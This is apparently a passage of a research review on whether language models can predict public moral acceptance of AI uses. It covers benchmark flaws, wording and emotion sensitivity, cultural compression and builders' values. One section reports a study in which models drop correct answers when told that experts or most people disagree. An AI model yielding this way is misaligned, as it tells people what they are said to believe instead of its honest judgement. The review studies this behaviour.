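A description can include the relevant facts and still be grammatically ambiguous. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". As Talat and colleagues note, the cheeseburger in the first phrase could be the weapon or the victim's food. Similarly, the product description "The AI rejects claims without human review" could mean that no person checks the rejections, or that the AI refuses to process any claim until a person has checked it. Annotators who read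 it differently would be rating different systems.

The word "should" is ambiguous in another way. Talat and colleagues explain that "should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. "Should we release the interviewer?" can likewise be about profit, law or morality, and a label of "yes" doesn't show which question the annotator answered.

### Old labels, leaked tests and answers from other models

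Labels also go out of date. *Social Chemistry* appeared in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so its annotators are unlikely to have had settled views on letting a chatbot write a wedding speech. *NormBank* specifies that its annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022. A developer who knows when the labels were collected can gather a few new ones to check whether opinions have changed.

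Tests can leak into training text. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and they warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available tests. If a model has memorised a share c of the test items and answers the others with accuracy a, its measured accuracy is

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that has memorised half the test items and gets 80% of the others right would score 90%. Jiang and colleagues ask researchers to fill in a form before they can download the Norm Bank, which may keep out the programs that collect training text from the web. But anyone can read the Reddit posts and advice columns behind it online. Writing new items for each test protects better against memorisation, and Snoswell and colleagues report that several recent projects use models to do this.

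Language models are reportedly being used more and more to supply the judgements. This is cheap, but the test then measures agreement with the labelling model rather than with people. Suppose the labelling model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer on 10% of items. A second model that made the same mistakes would score 100%, while a model that always agreed with people would score 90%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the worse predictor. Model-written labels are safer for training than for testing, provided that people label the final test.

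### Who picks out the relevant facts?

Many of these faults are common across the field, as the survey by Snoswell and colleagues shows. They searched for papers from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that the number was doubling about every 14 months. A paper can appear in more than one row:

| What the evaluation did | Papers (of 69) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of test cases | 66 | 96% |
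| Compared verdicts with a supposed ground truth | 52 | 75% |
| Used artificial dilemmas, such as runaway trolleys | 37 | 54% |
| Used staged everyday scenarios | 24 | 35% |
| Used cases found in real life | 14 | 20% |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

All but eight of the papers pose problems that a human would face, so the focus on human conduct isn't peculiar to Delphi.

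Snoswell and colleagues object to the idea of a ground truth because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, and combining their answers can produce nonsense. For example, three reviewers might all think the benefits interviewer is acceptable if, and only if, its errors are rare and its appeals process is fair. Ana thinks both conditions hold, Ben doubts that the appeals process is fair, and Chloe thinks there are too many errors. The panel then votes two to one that errors are rare, two to one that the appeals process is fair, and two to one to reject the interviewer. Each reviewer is consistent, but a model trained on the three majority labels would learn a contradiction.

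This is a serious objection to treating labels as the truth about ethical acceptability, but a forecast of what people will accept only has to match their answers.

The most important criticism for developers is of what Snoswell and colleagues call "moral packaging". In almost all the papers, the model is given a short scenario from which someone has already removed everything irrelevant. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and testing it on the rest. The one exception they identify is a 2021 test in which the model has to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information.

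Snoswell and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI systems that give moral advice or act on their own. With an acceptability predictor, the developer chooses how the system is presented. Suppose the developer writes, "Our AI interviews applicants and gives them a decision the same day." The sentence is true and sounds attractive, but it leaves out that the system learned from ten years of decisions in which caseworkers often turned down people with poor English, and that an appeal takes four months. A predictor could forecast the public's reaction to that sentence perfectly and still give no warning of these problems.

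The company can leave out relevant facts without being dishonest, since its staff may never have looked at the old decisions or may not realise that the delay in appeals matters. Noticing which facts are morally relevant is much of the work of an ethical review, and a predictor that only scores finished descriptions doesn't do it. A survey panel that reads the same description doesn't see the missing facts either, so comparing the model's forecast with the panel's ratings won't reveal the omission.

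A partial remedy is to have someone outside the product team write the description, using the design documents, trial interviews and complaints. A company that wants a language model to help could give it those files and check whether it finds problems reviewers already know about. The files should include plenty of routine material, since selecting only the suspicious interviews would again leave the model little to find.

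### What better data would need

Predicting acceptance most obviously requires a large collection of realistic AI uses, each with a fixed set of facts about who decides, what happens after an error and who bears the consequences. The collection should keep individual ratings, with their dates and some information about the raters, and the raters should include enough people whom each system would affect. Snoswell and colleagues would add the reasons behind the judgements, and cases drawn from the unedited records of working AI systems.

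No dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine these features, though several have some of them. Eriksson and colleagues provide the widest range of AI uses with open data. Mun and colleagues collected people's reasons and details about their backgrounds, but for only ten uses. Russo and colleagues kept the full spread of judgements on real dilemmas, but the dilemmas all concern human conduct. Snoswell and colleagues also mention a 2025 study led by Kilov that tests whether models can identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case.

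A better training set need not be very expensive. Ten ratings per item give fairly reliable averages. If each participant rated 12 items, as in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 2,000 AI uses would require about 1,700 people, less than three times as many as took part in that survey. About 600 more people could provide 70 ratings for each of the 100 uses in a separate test set, which the researchers would have to keep off the web.

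## Whether predictions survive a change of wording or country

Even a better collection of labelled AI uses would describe each use in only one of many possible ways, and its ratings would probably come from one country. The company with the benefits interviewer will rewrite the product's description many times before release, and may later sell the product abroad. Its predictions should change when an edit changes what the product does, stay the same when an edit changes only the style, and account for differences between countries. Researchers have tested language models on all three requirements, but almost always with everyday human conduct rather than uses of AI.

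### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Schröder and colleagues first confirmed that four language models rate 30 familiar moral scenarios almost exactly as people do. They then edited the scenarios to change the meaning while keeping most of the words, sometimes by replacing a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

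The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. Each model rated every sentence ten times. Both people and models received a warning that odd wording was not a mistake.

| Original act | Edited version | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
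| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | ... for its key | +3.36 → −0.47 | +3.64 → +3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

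Across the 30 scenarios, the edits changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlation between model and human ratings, which had been at least 0.97, fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

Even those lower figures make the models look better than they are. People's ratings of the edited sentences still correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of the originals, because many edits weakened a good or bad deed without reversing it. A program that ignored the edits and repeated the original human ratings would therefore score 0.54. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 and GPT-3.5 0.46. Llama (0.64) and Centaur (0.61) did slightly better, but with only 30 sentences that difference could easily be chance.

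Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that language models generalise from similar text, not similar meaning, fits most of GPT-4o-mini's ratings but is too sweeping. GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps rose by 2.4 points when the sentence was about rats instead of cats, and Llama's ratings moved about half as far as people's. Some of the edited sentences, such as one about removing pizza from a dead body, are also so strange that people disagreed widely about them.

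Llama and Centaur had similar results, so Centaur's extra training on ten million human answers made almost no difference. This is a reason to doubt that more data will solve the problem. Extra labels may not help a predictor much if they all belong to ordinary sentences where the usual words have their usual moral meaning.

A model can easily make the same mistake with descriptions of AI systems. "The AI drafts each decision and a caseworker signs it" and "A caseworker drafts each decision and the AI signs it" contain nearly the same words, but the second system gives the AI the final say. A model that makes this mistake would predict about the same approval for both.

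### What a high correlation can hide

In familiar sentences, the individual words and the overall meaning lead to the same rating. Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree is a good deed, and "rescue" and "kitten" mostly appear in approving sentences. A model that uses only the words gives the same rating as one that uses the meaning, so even a perfect correlation on such sentences can't distinguish the two models.

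Adding a few unusual sentences to the test doesn't help much, because getting them wrong barely lowers the correlation. Suppose people rate 50 acts at +3 and 50 at −3, and a model matches them except on four acts, two of each kind, where it gets the sign wrong. The correlation is then (96 − 4) / 100 = 0.92, which most researchers would call excellent. But if those four are the acts where an unusual detail reverses people's judgment, a developer most needs the model to get them right, since a new product is likely to have unusual details.

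Correlations can hide other errors too. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people and two OpenAI models rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. If a company asked such a model to compare ten draft designs, all ten might get the same score.

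### The same facts, told differently

A model can also make the opposite mistake and change its verdict when only the way a dilemma is told has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 Reddit posts about everyday dilemmas. A language model rewrote each post while preserving the conflict, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

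Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a minor sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were rerun on the same text (4% to 13%). Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%. Some of this may be reasonable, since a reader might also judge a story differently when the narrator is no longer the person who stands to gain. It would still be a problem for a developer, because product descriptions switch freely between "our AI interviews you" and "the system interviews applicants".

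Changing how the models were asked affected their verdicts even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested 1,200 of the texts in three further formats, one asking for an explanation before the verdict, one putting the instructions in a separate system message, and one giving no instructions. The first two produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three agreed in 35.7% of cases. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary posts. The sample contained equal numbers of all four verdicts, so a quarter of it consisted of cases in which no one is at fault, where verdicts are least stable. The format without instructions also produced free-form advice that another model had to convert into a verdict. Even so, anyone comparing forecasts for two designs should use exactly the same prompt for both.

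### Emotional phrasing

Marketing copy usually comes with feelings attached, and these can move a rating as well. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 debatable situations from Social Chemistry and wrote two more versions of each. Someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated every version from 1 to 7. Five of them show the range of results:

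| Model | Mean shift, positive emotion | Mean shift, negative emotion | Standard deviation of the shifts (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 1.01, 1.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.56, 2.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 1.08, 1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 1.09, 1.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.82, 0.79 |

Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are small enough for a company to run on its own computers. A single emotional phrase moved Qwen's ratings by more than a point on average. The average ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, but the last column shows that individual ratings still went up or down by most of a point and that these changes cancelled out. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between runs.

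Some shifts are reasonable, since feelings can be morally relevant. Remorse raised the models' ratings, much as a judge may be lenient with an offender who is sorry. Saim and Jiang also had four annotators rate 100 of the situations. Their ratings rose by 0.20 with a positive emotion and by 0.25 with a negative one, so they didn't penalise negative feelings as most of the models did. But the annotators' individual shifts with a negative emotion ranged from −0.26 to +0.85, and four people are too few to show how the public would react.

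### Yielding to pressure

Companies also often mention who approves of their product. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked again with a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer. The moral questions came from the ETHICS collection, and the factual ones from two standard knowledge tests.

On factual questions, strong claims of this kind led the models to correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both rates were 37%. The ratio of the first rate to the second, averaged across models, was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can partly distinguish good advice from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

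This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If first answers are unrelated to the labels, sorting them into "right" and "wrong" splits them at random. A claim that contradicts the model's answer should then change it equally often in both groups, giving a ratio of 1 however well the models can judge moral questions. The question format may have lowered the accuracy, since GPT-4o scored 48.6%, while a much smaller open model in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* matched the human majority on 79% of another selection from ETHICS.

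Unsupported claims about what others think reversed more than a third of the models' moral answers, ranging from about 10% for one version of Llama to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions more than halved both kinds of yielding, to 16% and 17%. Asking them to reason step by step raised both to about 51%.

Adding "leading ethicists helped design it" to the benefits interviewer's description could therefore raise the forecast, even though the phrase contains no information about the interviews. The ethicists' involvement may also impress people. The company should include the phrase only if the public will see it, and then show it to both the model and any survey panel used to check the forecast.

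### Do newer models and better prompts help?

Harmless rewording appears to have little effect on newer models' verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral scenarios, each worded in two equivalent ways. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both versions in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Together with the small average effect of emotion on GPT-5.1, this is fair evidence that newer models are less sensitive to style.

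Ten pairs is a small test, though, and a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same while the rating behind it changes. A model that ignored small edits would also get a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini failed in this way when "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully", so consistency across paraphrases is a good sign only if the model also responds to changes in meaning. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment by Schröder and colleagues with newer models. Newer models may well do much better, since the four in that experiment are far behind the best models of late 2026.

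*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes work by Lutz and colleagues in which careful prompts helped some models approximate the distribution of people's answers to a range of social-science questions. But minor changes in the prompt's format could alter the results dramatically.

The company can test its own predictor for both faults. It could write several neutral versions of one description and average the forecasts. If wording adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the errors are independent, averaging four versions halves it to 0.4. Averaging doesn't correct a model that misses a reversal. To detect that fault, the company needs pairs of descriptions that differ in one important fact, such as whether applicants can appeal, and survey ratings of both. If people rate the two versions 1.5 points apart and the model predicts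 a difference of 0.2, the company shouldn't use the model to choose between designs.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can give the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares models with people on 500 questions about human conduct, adapted from ETHICS. Three annotators judged each question, and for 300 of the questions the annotators and the models also picked reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% or 89% of the questions.

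In one question, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because they stole the car. The annotators and the models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant, because the toll is due whether or not the car is stolen, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The annotators also appealed to the duty to keep promises more often than the models did.

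The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of moral principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If a person picks harm and promise-breaking and a model picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/3. The average overlap between models and people was 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.24 for excuses.

Even two annotators overlapped by only 0.42 and 0.27, so most of the mismatch in those numbers is ordinary disagreement between people explaining a moral judgement. The consistent tilt towards "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference, although there were only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background. The reason a model selects from a list may also have little to do with what produced its verdict.

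*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar split with more participants. It used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the physician's character across the four versions. In the main sample of 125 people, however, reporting the fraud did not raise ratings of the physician's desire to help others, and it raised suspicion of hostility towards a colleague by 0.66 points on a six-point scale. All five models rated the whistleblower's desire to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility changed little or in inconsistent directions.

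The same data also show that a high correlation can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave almost identical character ratings to a physician who kept quiet (4.09) and one who went to the press (4.08), yet its ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions.

The grounds for a prediction may not matter if the company only wants a forecast for its present product, but they start to matter when it changes the product. Suppose people reject the benefits interviewer because nobody answers for its decisions, and a model predicts rejection because it associates refused benefits with hardship. The forecast is right, so a test on the original design would not reveal the problem. If the company then makes a named caseworker responsible for every decision, approval rises, but the model still predicts rejection because refusals cause as much hardship as before.

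### Ninety societies

Language models can estimate average American ratings of everyday behaviour quite accurately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether they can do the same elsewhere, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covers 150 scenarios that combine 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing or kissing, with 10 situations. None of the scenarios involves AI. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

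| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Size of estimated differences between societies (1 = as measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

All the figures are averages. The first column shows that the models can rank behaviours within a society, but this requires little information about that society. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost everywhere, so a program that gave every society the same world-average ratings could do well on this measure. The second column shows how well the models predict which societies are more tolerant of a given behaviour, and all four did badly. A company that tested a model on many products in many countries at once could get a high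 overall correlation and miss this failure.

The third column shows what the researchers call compression: for each scenario, the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey means. If people in one country rate a behaviour +1.5 and people in another rate it −0.5, the difference is 2 points. A model with a compression of 0.47 might estimate +0.97 and +0.03, a difference of 0.94. The order is right, but the second estimate is just on the acceptable side of neutral when people in that country disapprove.

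If compression were the only problem, the company could roughly double every estimated difference and be done. But the models also often misjudge which countries are the tolerant ones, and stretching a wrong difference makes it worse. Take GPT-5's average figures as if they described a single scenario, and set the variance of the survey means across societies to 1. If the company multiplies the model's differences by k, the mean squared error is

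1 + (0.49k)² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49k

Giving every society the same forecast (k = 0) produces an error of 1. Using GPT-5's estimates as they are (k = 1) lowers the error to 0.98, and doubling the estimated differences between societies (k = 2) raises it to 1.43. The error is lowest, at 0.93, when the differences are shrunk to about 55% of their size. By this rough calculation, GPT-5's estimates for individual societies improve the forecast very little for a typical scenario, and the company should discount the estimated differences even though they are already modest.

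The models predicted cultural differences better for behaviours that people criticise as vulgar, perhaps because people write more openly about them. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking.

The survey's samples aren't nationally representative, and about 70% of the participants were students, but this probably doesn't explain the poor results. In societies with enough students to compare, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings hardly improved its accuracy. Sampling error matters a little more, but a perfect predictor could still have reached a correlation of about 0.90.

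The models' errors were also larger in less developed countries. Most of that pattern disappeared when the researchers allowed for two features of the ratings: how unusual a society's norms are, and how strongly its people distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

### Asking in the local language

All of those prompts were in English, while the survey participants had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the prompts in the local survey language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the compression shrank by 22% to 69%. But the additional differences weren't always correct. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the predicted differences matched the surveyed ones better for only two of the four models.

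Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries' ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic. A prompt in Arabic may bring out norms that the model associates with Arabic speakers in general, which would not help a company learn whether Algerians and Saudis disagree.

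Rewording the question didn't remove the compression either. It persisted when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a named society, and when they replaced the rating scale with one from 0 to 100. Nor is there much sign that a newer version solves the problem, since GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. (GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

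### When the prompt names no country

A developer may ask how acceptable people would find a product without saying which people. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about all 150 scenarios in this way and compared the answers with each model's estimates for the 90 named societies. The answers from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to their estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States just behind.

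The match is with each model's own picture of the United States. When the comparison used the actual survey results, the American averages ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90. A company that leaves out the country will therefore tend to get a forecast for the model's idea of America, which may be somewhat wrong for Americans too. This doesn't establish whether the default also reflects the values of the people who build the models.

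### From manners to uses of AI

Results about kissing and newspapers can't show how well a model would predict German or Brazilian opinion of an AI benefits interviewer. Predictions about AI uses might be worse, because people have written about manners for centuries but about chatbots for only a few years. They might be better for some uses if models predict cultural differences more accurately when people discuss them openly. In that case, opinion of a use that has caused national arguments, such as police facial recognition, may be easier to predict than opinion of an administrative use that has drawn little attention. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

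The experiments with wording carry over more directly, because a model processes a product description the same way it processes a story about a beard. The errors may still differ in size, because real product descriptions are longer than one sentence, and an important fact that appears three times is harder to miss than a single changed letter. A company that translates its description for a new country faces both problems at once, because translation also changes the wording.

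Until somebody runs those tests, a company that plans to sell the interviewer in two countries should survey people in both. It needs more participants than it would for one country, because the difference between two averages contains the sampling error of each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 70 people per country give the difference a standard error of

√(2²/70 + 2²/70) ≈ 0.34 points

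With 300 people per country, the standard error falls to 0.16, which is enough to detect a half-point difference fairly reliably.

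## Whose values the predictor carries

A company that surveys every country where it plans to sell must still choose whom to ask, how to describe the product, which moral qualities to offer respondents, how to combine the answers and what score counts as a pass. If it uses a language model, the model's developer has made further choices for it. Two teams could each build a predictor that matches their own survey data perfectly and still get different verdicts on the benefits interviewer.

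### Choices that change the result

Most people on a general survey panel would never sit the interview. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans, about a fifth of them claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30% more false rejections. About half the participants answered for themselves, and the rest guessed how the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in all 36 combinations of speed and error, by 5.9 points on average. In a British study of 1,462 people, about half of them claimants, the gap was 5.7 points.

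That is small next to the differences within each group. When the AI in the British study was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, individual answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, about 42% of claimants are more willing than the typical non-claimant. But the gap points the same way for every combination, and it can decide whether a product passes. Suppose claimants give the interviewer an average of 46, non-claimants give it 52, and the pass mark is 50:

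| How the company combines the two groups | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mirrors the population (20% claimants) | 50.8 | Pass |
| Each group counts for half | 49.0 | Fail |
| Each group has to reach the pass mark | 46 and 52 | Fail |

The pass mark matters as much as the panel. A mark of 50 means that people have to like the AI at least as much as a public servant. British participants gave the AI that was as fast and accurate as a person an average of only 45.4, so it would fail. With a mark of 45, it would pass, and so would the interviewer under all three rules.

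Results also depend on the units in the description. For each 1% cut in the waiting time, the American and British participants both accepted about 0.2 percentage points more false rejections. For each week saved, the Americans accepted about 2.4 points more and the British about 5, because a week was an eighth of the usual wait in the American study and a quarter of it in the British one. A predictor that had learned the value of "a week" from one agency would be wrong about another with a longer wait.

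A third study, of 800 Americans, found that claimants put about half as much weight on speed as non-claimants did, but nearly the same weight on accuracy. A description that opens with "same-day decisions" will therefore impress non-claimants more than claimants.

The weights depend on which uses of AI the survey covers. In the regressions by Eriksson and colleagues, benefit has a much larger weight for personal uses than for organisational ones. A predictor built mainly on ratings of personal uses would therefore overestimate how much greater usefulness would increase people's acceptance of an organisational use such as an AI interviewer.

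The list of moral qualities can also reflect the builders' ideas of what counts as a good reason. Some people think "it's unnatural" is not a moral objection, and a team that agreed might leave unnaturalness off the questionnaire. If two organisational uses differ only in their unnaturalness scores, 0.1 and 0.6, the five-quality formula rates them 1.3 points apart, while a formula without unnaturalness would rate them the same.

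### Experts and the public

The company could save money by having its engineers estimate the risk and benefit scores. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, give a good reason not to. They compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, using their list of 71 statements about the future of AI. Here are the averages, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the weights that best predict each group's overall judgement of AI:

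| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Perceived benefit | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Overall value | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Weight of risk | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight of benefit | +0.703 | +0.623 |

The public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third. These weights describe differences between people, so they don't match the weights the same researchers found when comparing topics.

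Different weights can reverse a verdict. Imagine a use of AI with a benefit of 0.30 and a risk of 0.75. The public's weights give

0.703 × 0.30 − 0.361 × 0.75 ≈ −0.06

and the experts' weights give

0.623 × 0.30 − 0.195 × 0.75 ≈ +0.04

so the same use looks slightly bad to one group and slightly good to the other. This calculation leaves out the regressions' starting values, −0.036 for the public and −0.101 for the experts. With those included, both results are negative.

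On average, nearly all of the gap between the experts and the public comes from how much risk and benefit each group sees, rather than how it weights them. Putting the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' complete formula gives −0.20, the same as the public's own judgement. Putting the experts' perceptions into the public's formula gives 0.00. Engineers who fill in the risk and benefit scores themselves will probably make the forecast too optimistic, even if the formula comes from a survey of the public.

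Some of the difference may have little to do with expertise. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own networks and by emailing researchers. Of the 119 experts, 93 were men. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a wider gap between 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, all surveyed in 2025. Among the public, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Training AI on copyrighted material without consent was acceptable to 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public.

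The respondents were mostly European volunteers recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so 83% is a poor estimate of public opinion. The survey does show that practitioners disagree. About half of them expected AI's long-term effect to be negative, so which engineers a company asks could matter too.

### Does learning from examples reduce the builders' influence?

Jiang and colleagues argue that Delphi reflects less of its builders' morality because it learned from many people's verdicts instead of from rules the builders wrote. Two audits have examined whose morality it reflects.

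Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard moral questionnaires. Its answers put personal autonomy ahead of religion and community, and care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. They agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming some people for a greater good. Psychologists have found most parts of this pattern among young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, which fits what researchers know about Delphi's annotators.

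The match isn't perfect. Delphi rated diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five as acceptable. It rated the acts in all five stories about harmless but disgusting behavior as wrong, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. People who base their morality on autonomy tend to tolerate such acts. Delphi also rated 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

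*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi with users of ISideWith, a website that matches Americans to political parties, on 21 social issues such as abortion and the death penalty. It treated Delphi's probability of "yes" as a forecast of the percentage of people who would say yes. On average, the forecast was off by 39 percentage points for all users, about 28 for Democrats and about 55 for Republicans. Delphi's predictions were also just as confident on issues that divide Americans as on issues where they mostly agree.

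The distance from all users is partly a result of that certainty, because a model that nearly always answers close to 0% or 100% will be far from a divided public whichever side it takes. The difference between the two parties is better evidence of a political lean, but the wording may have exaggerated it. Rystrøm phrased every statement affirmatively, and most of them express liberal positions, such as support for same-sex marriage. Fraser and colleagues had found that Delphi agreed with every statement in one of their questionnaires, and a model that tends to agree would give answers closer to those of Democrats on Rystrøm's list. Reversing half the statements would show whether the difference comes from a political lean or a tendency to agree. The users of ISideWith also aren't a representative sample.

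The audits give Jiang and colleagues some support, since Delphi's answers resemble those of the people who supplied its labels. But neither audit measured the views of the AI2 researchers who built Delphi. If those researchers are also mostly liberal and highly educated, the same results would also fit a model that reflected their views rather than the labelers'.

Delphi's builders also kept control of it after training. According to early press reports, Delphi classified aborting a baby as murder, but the later version that Fraser and colleagues tested classified it as acceptable. About 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% did not, so some people would have disagreed with either answer. Whatever the reason, the answer changed with a new version of the software, and the builders decide which version the public gets.

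### Do language models express their makers' outlook?

A company that relies on a general language model has even less control over these choices. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024; journal version 2026). The request did not mention politics or morality. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person.

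American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. Both the language and the maker differ in that comparison, but American models also differed from one another when all were prompted in English. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and the environment, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok.

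The data don't fully support the paper's title. Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and region but did not measure the creators' ideology, and they say they couldn't identify what caused the differences.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found little sign that Chinese and American models hold different values. They gave ten models from each country a moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models.

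Both findings may be correct. A Chinese company has strong legal and commercial reasons to control its model's answers about Hong Kong activists, but fewer reasons to adjust its answers about divorce. The answers about divorce may come mainly from training text that companies around the world share. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also uses shared training text to explain why every model it tested leaned left, with little variation. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political test.

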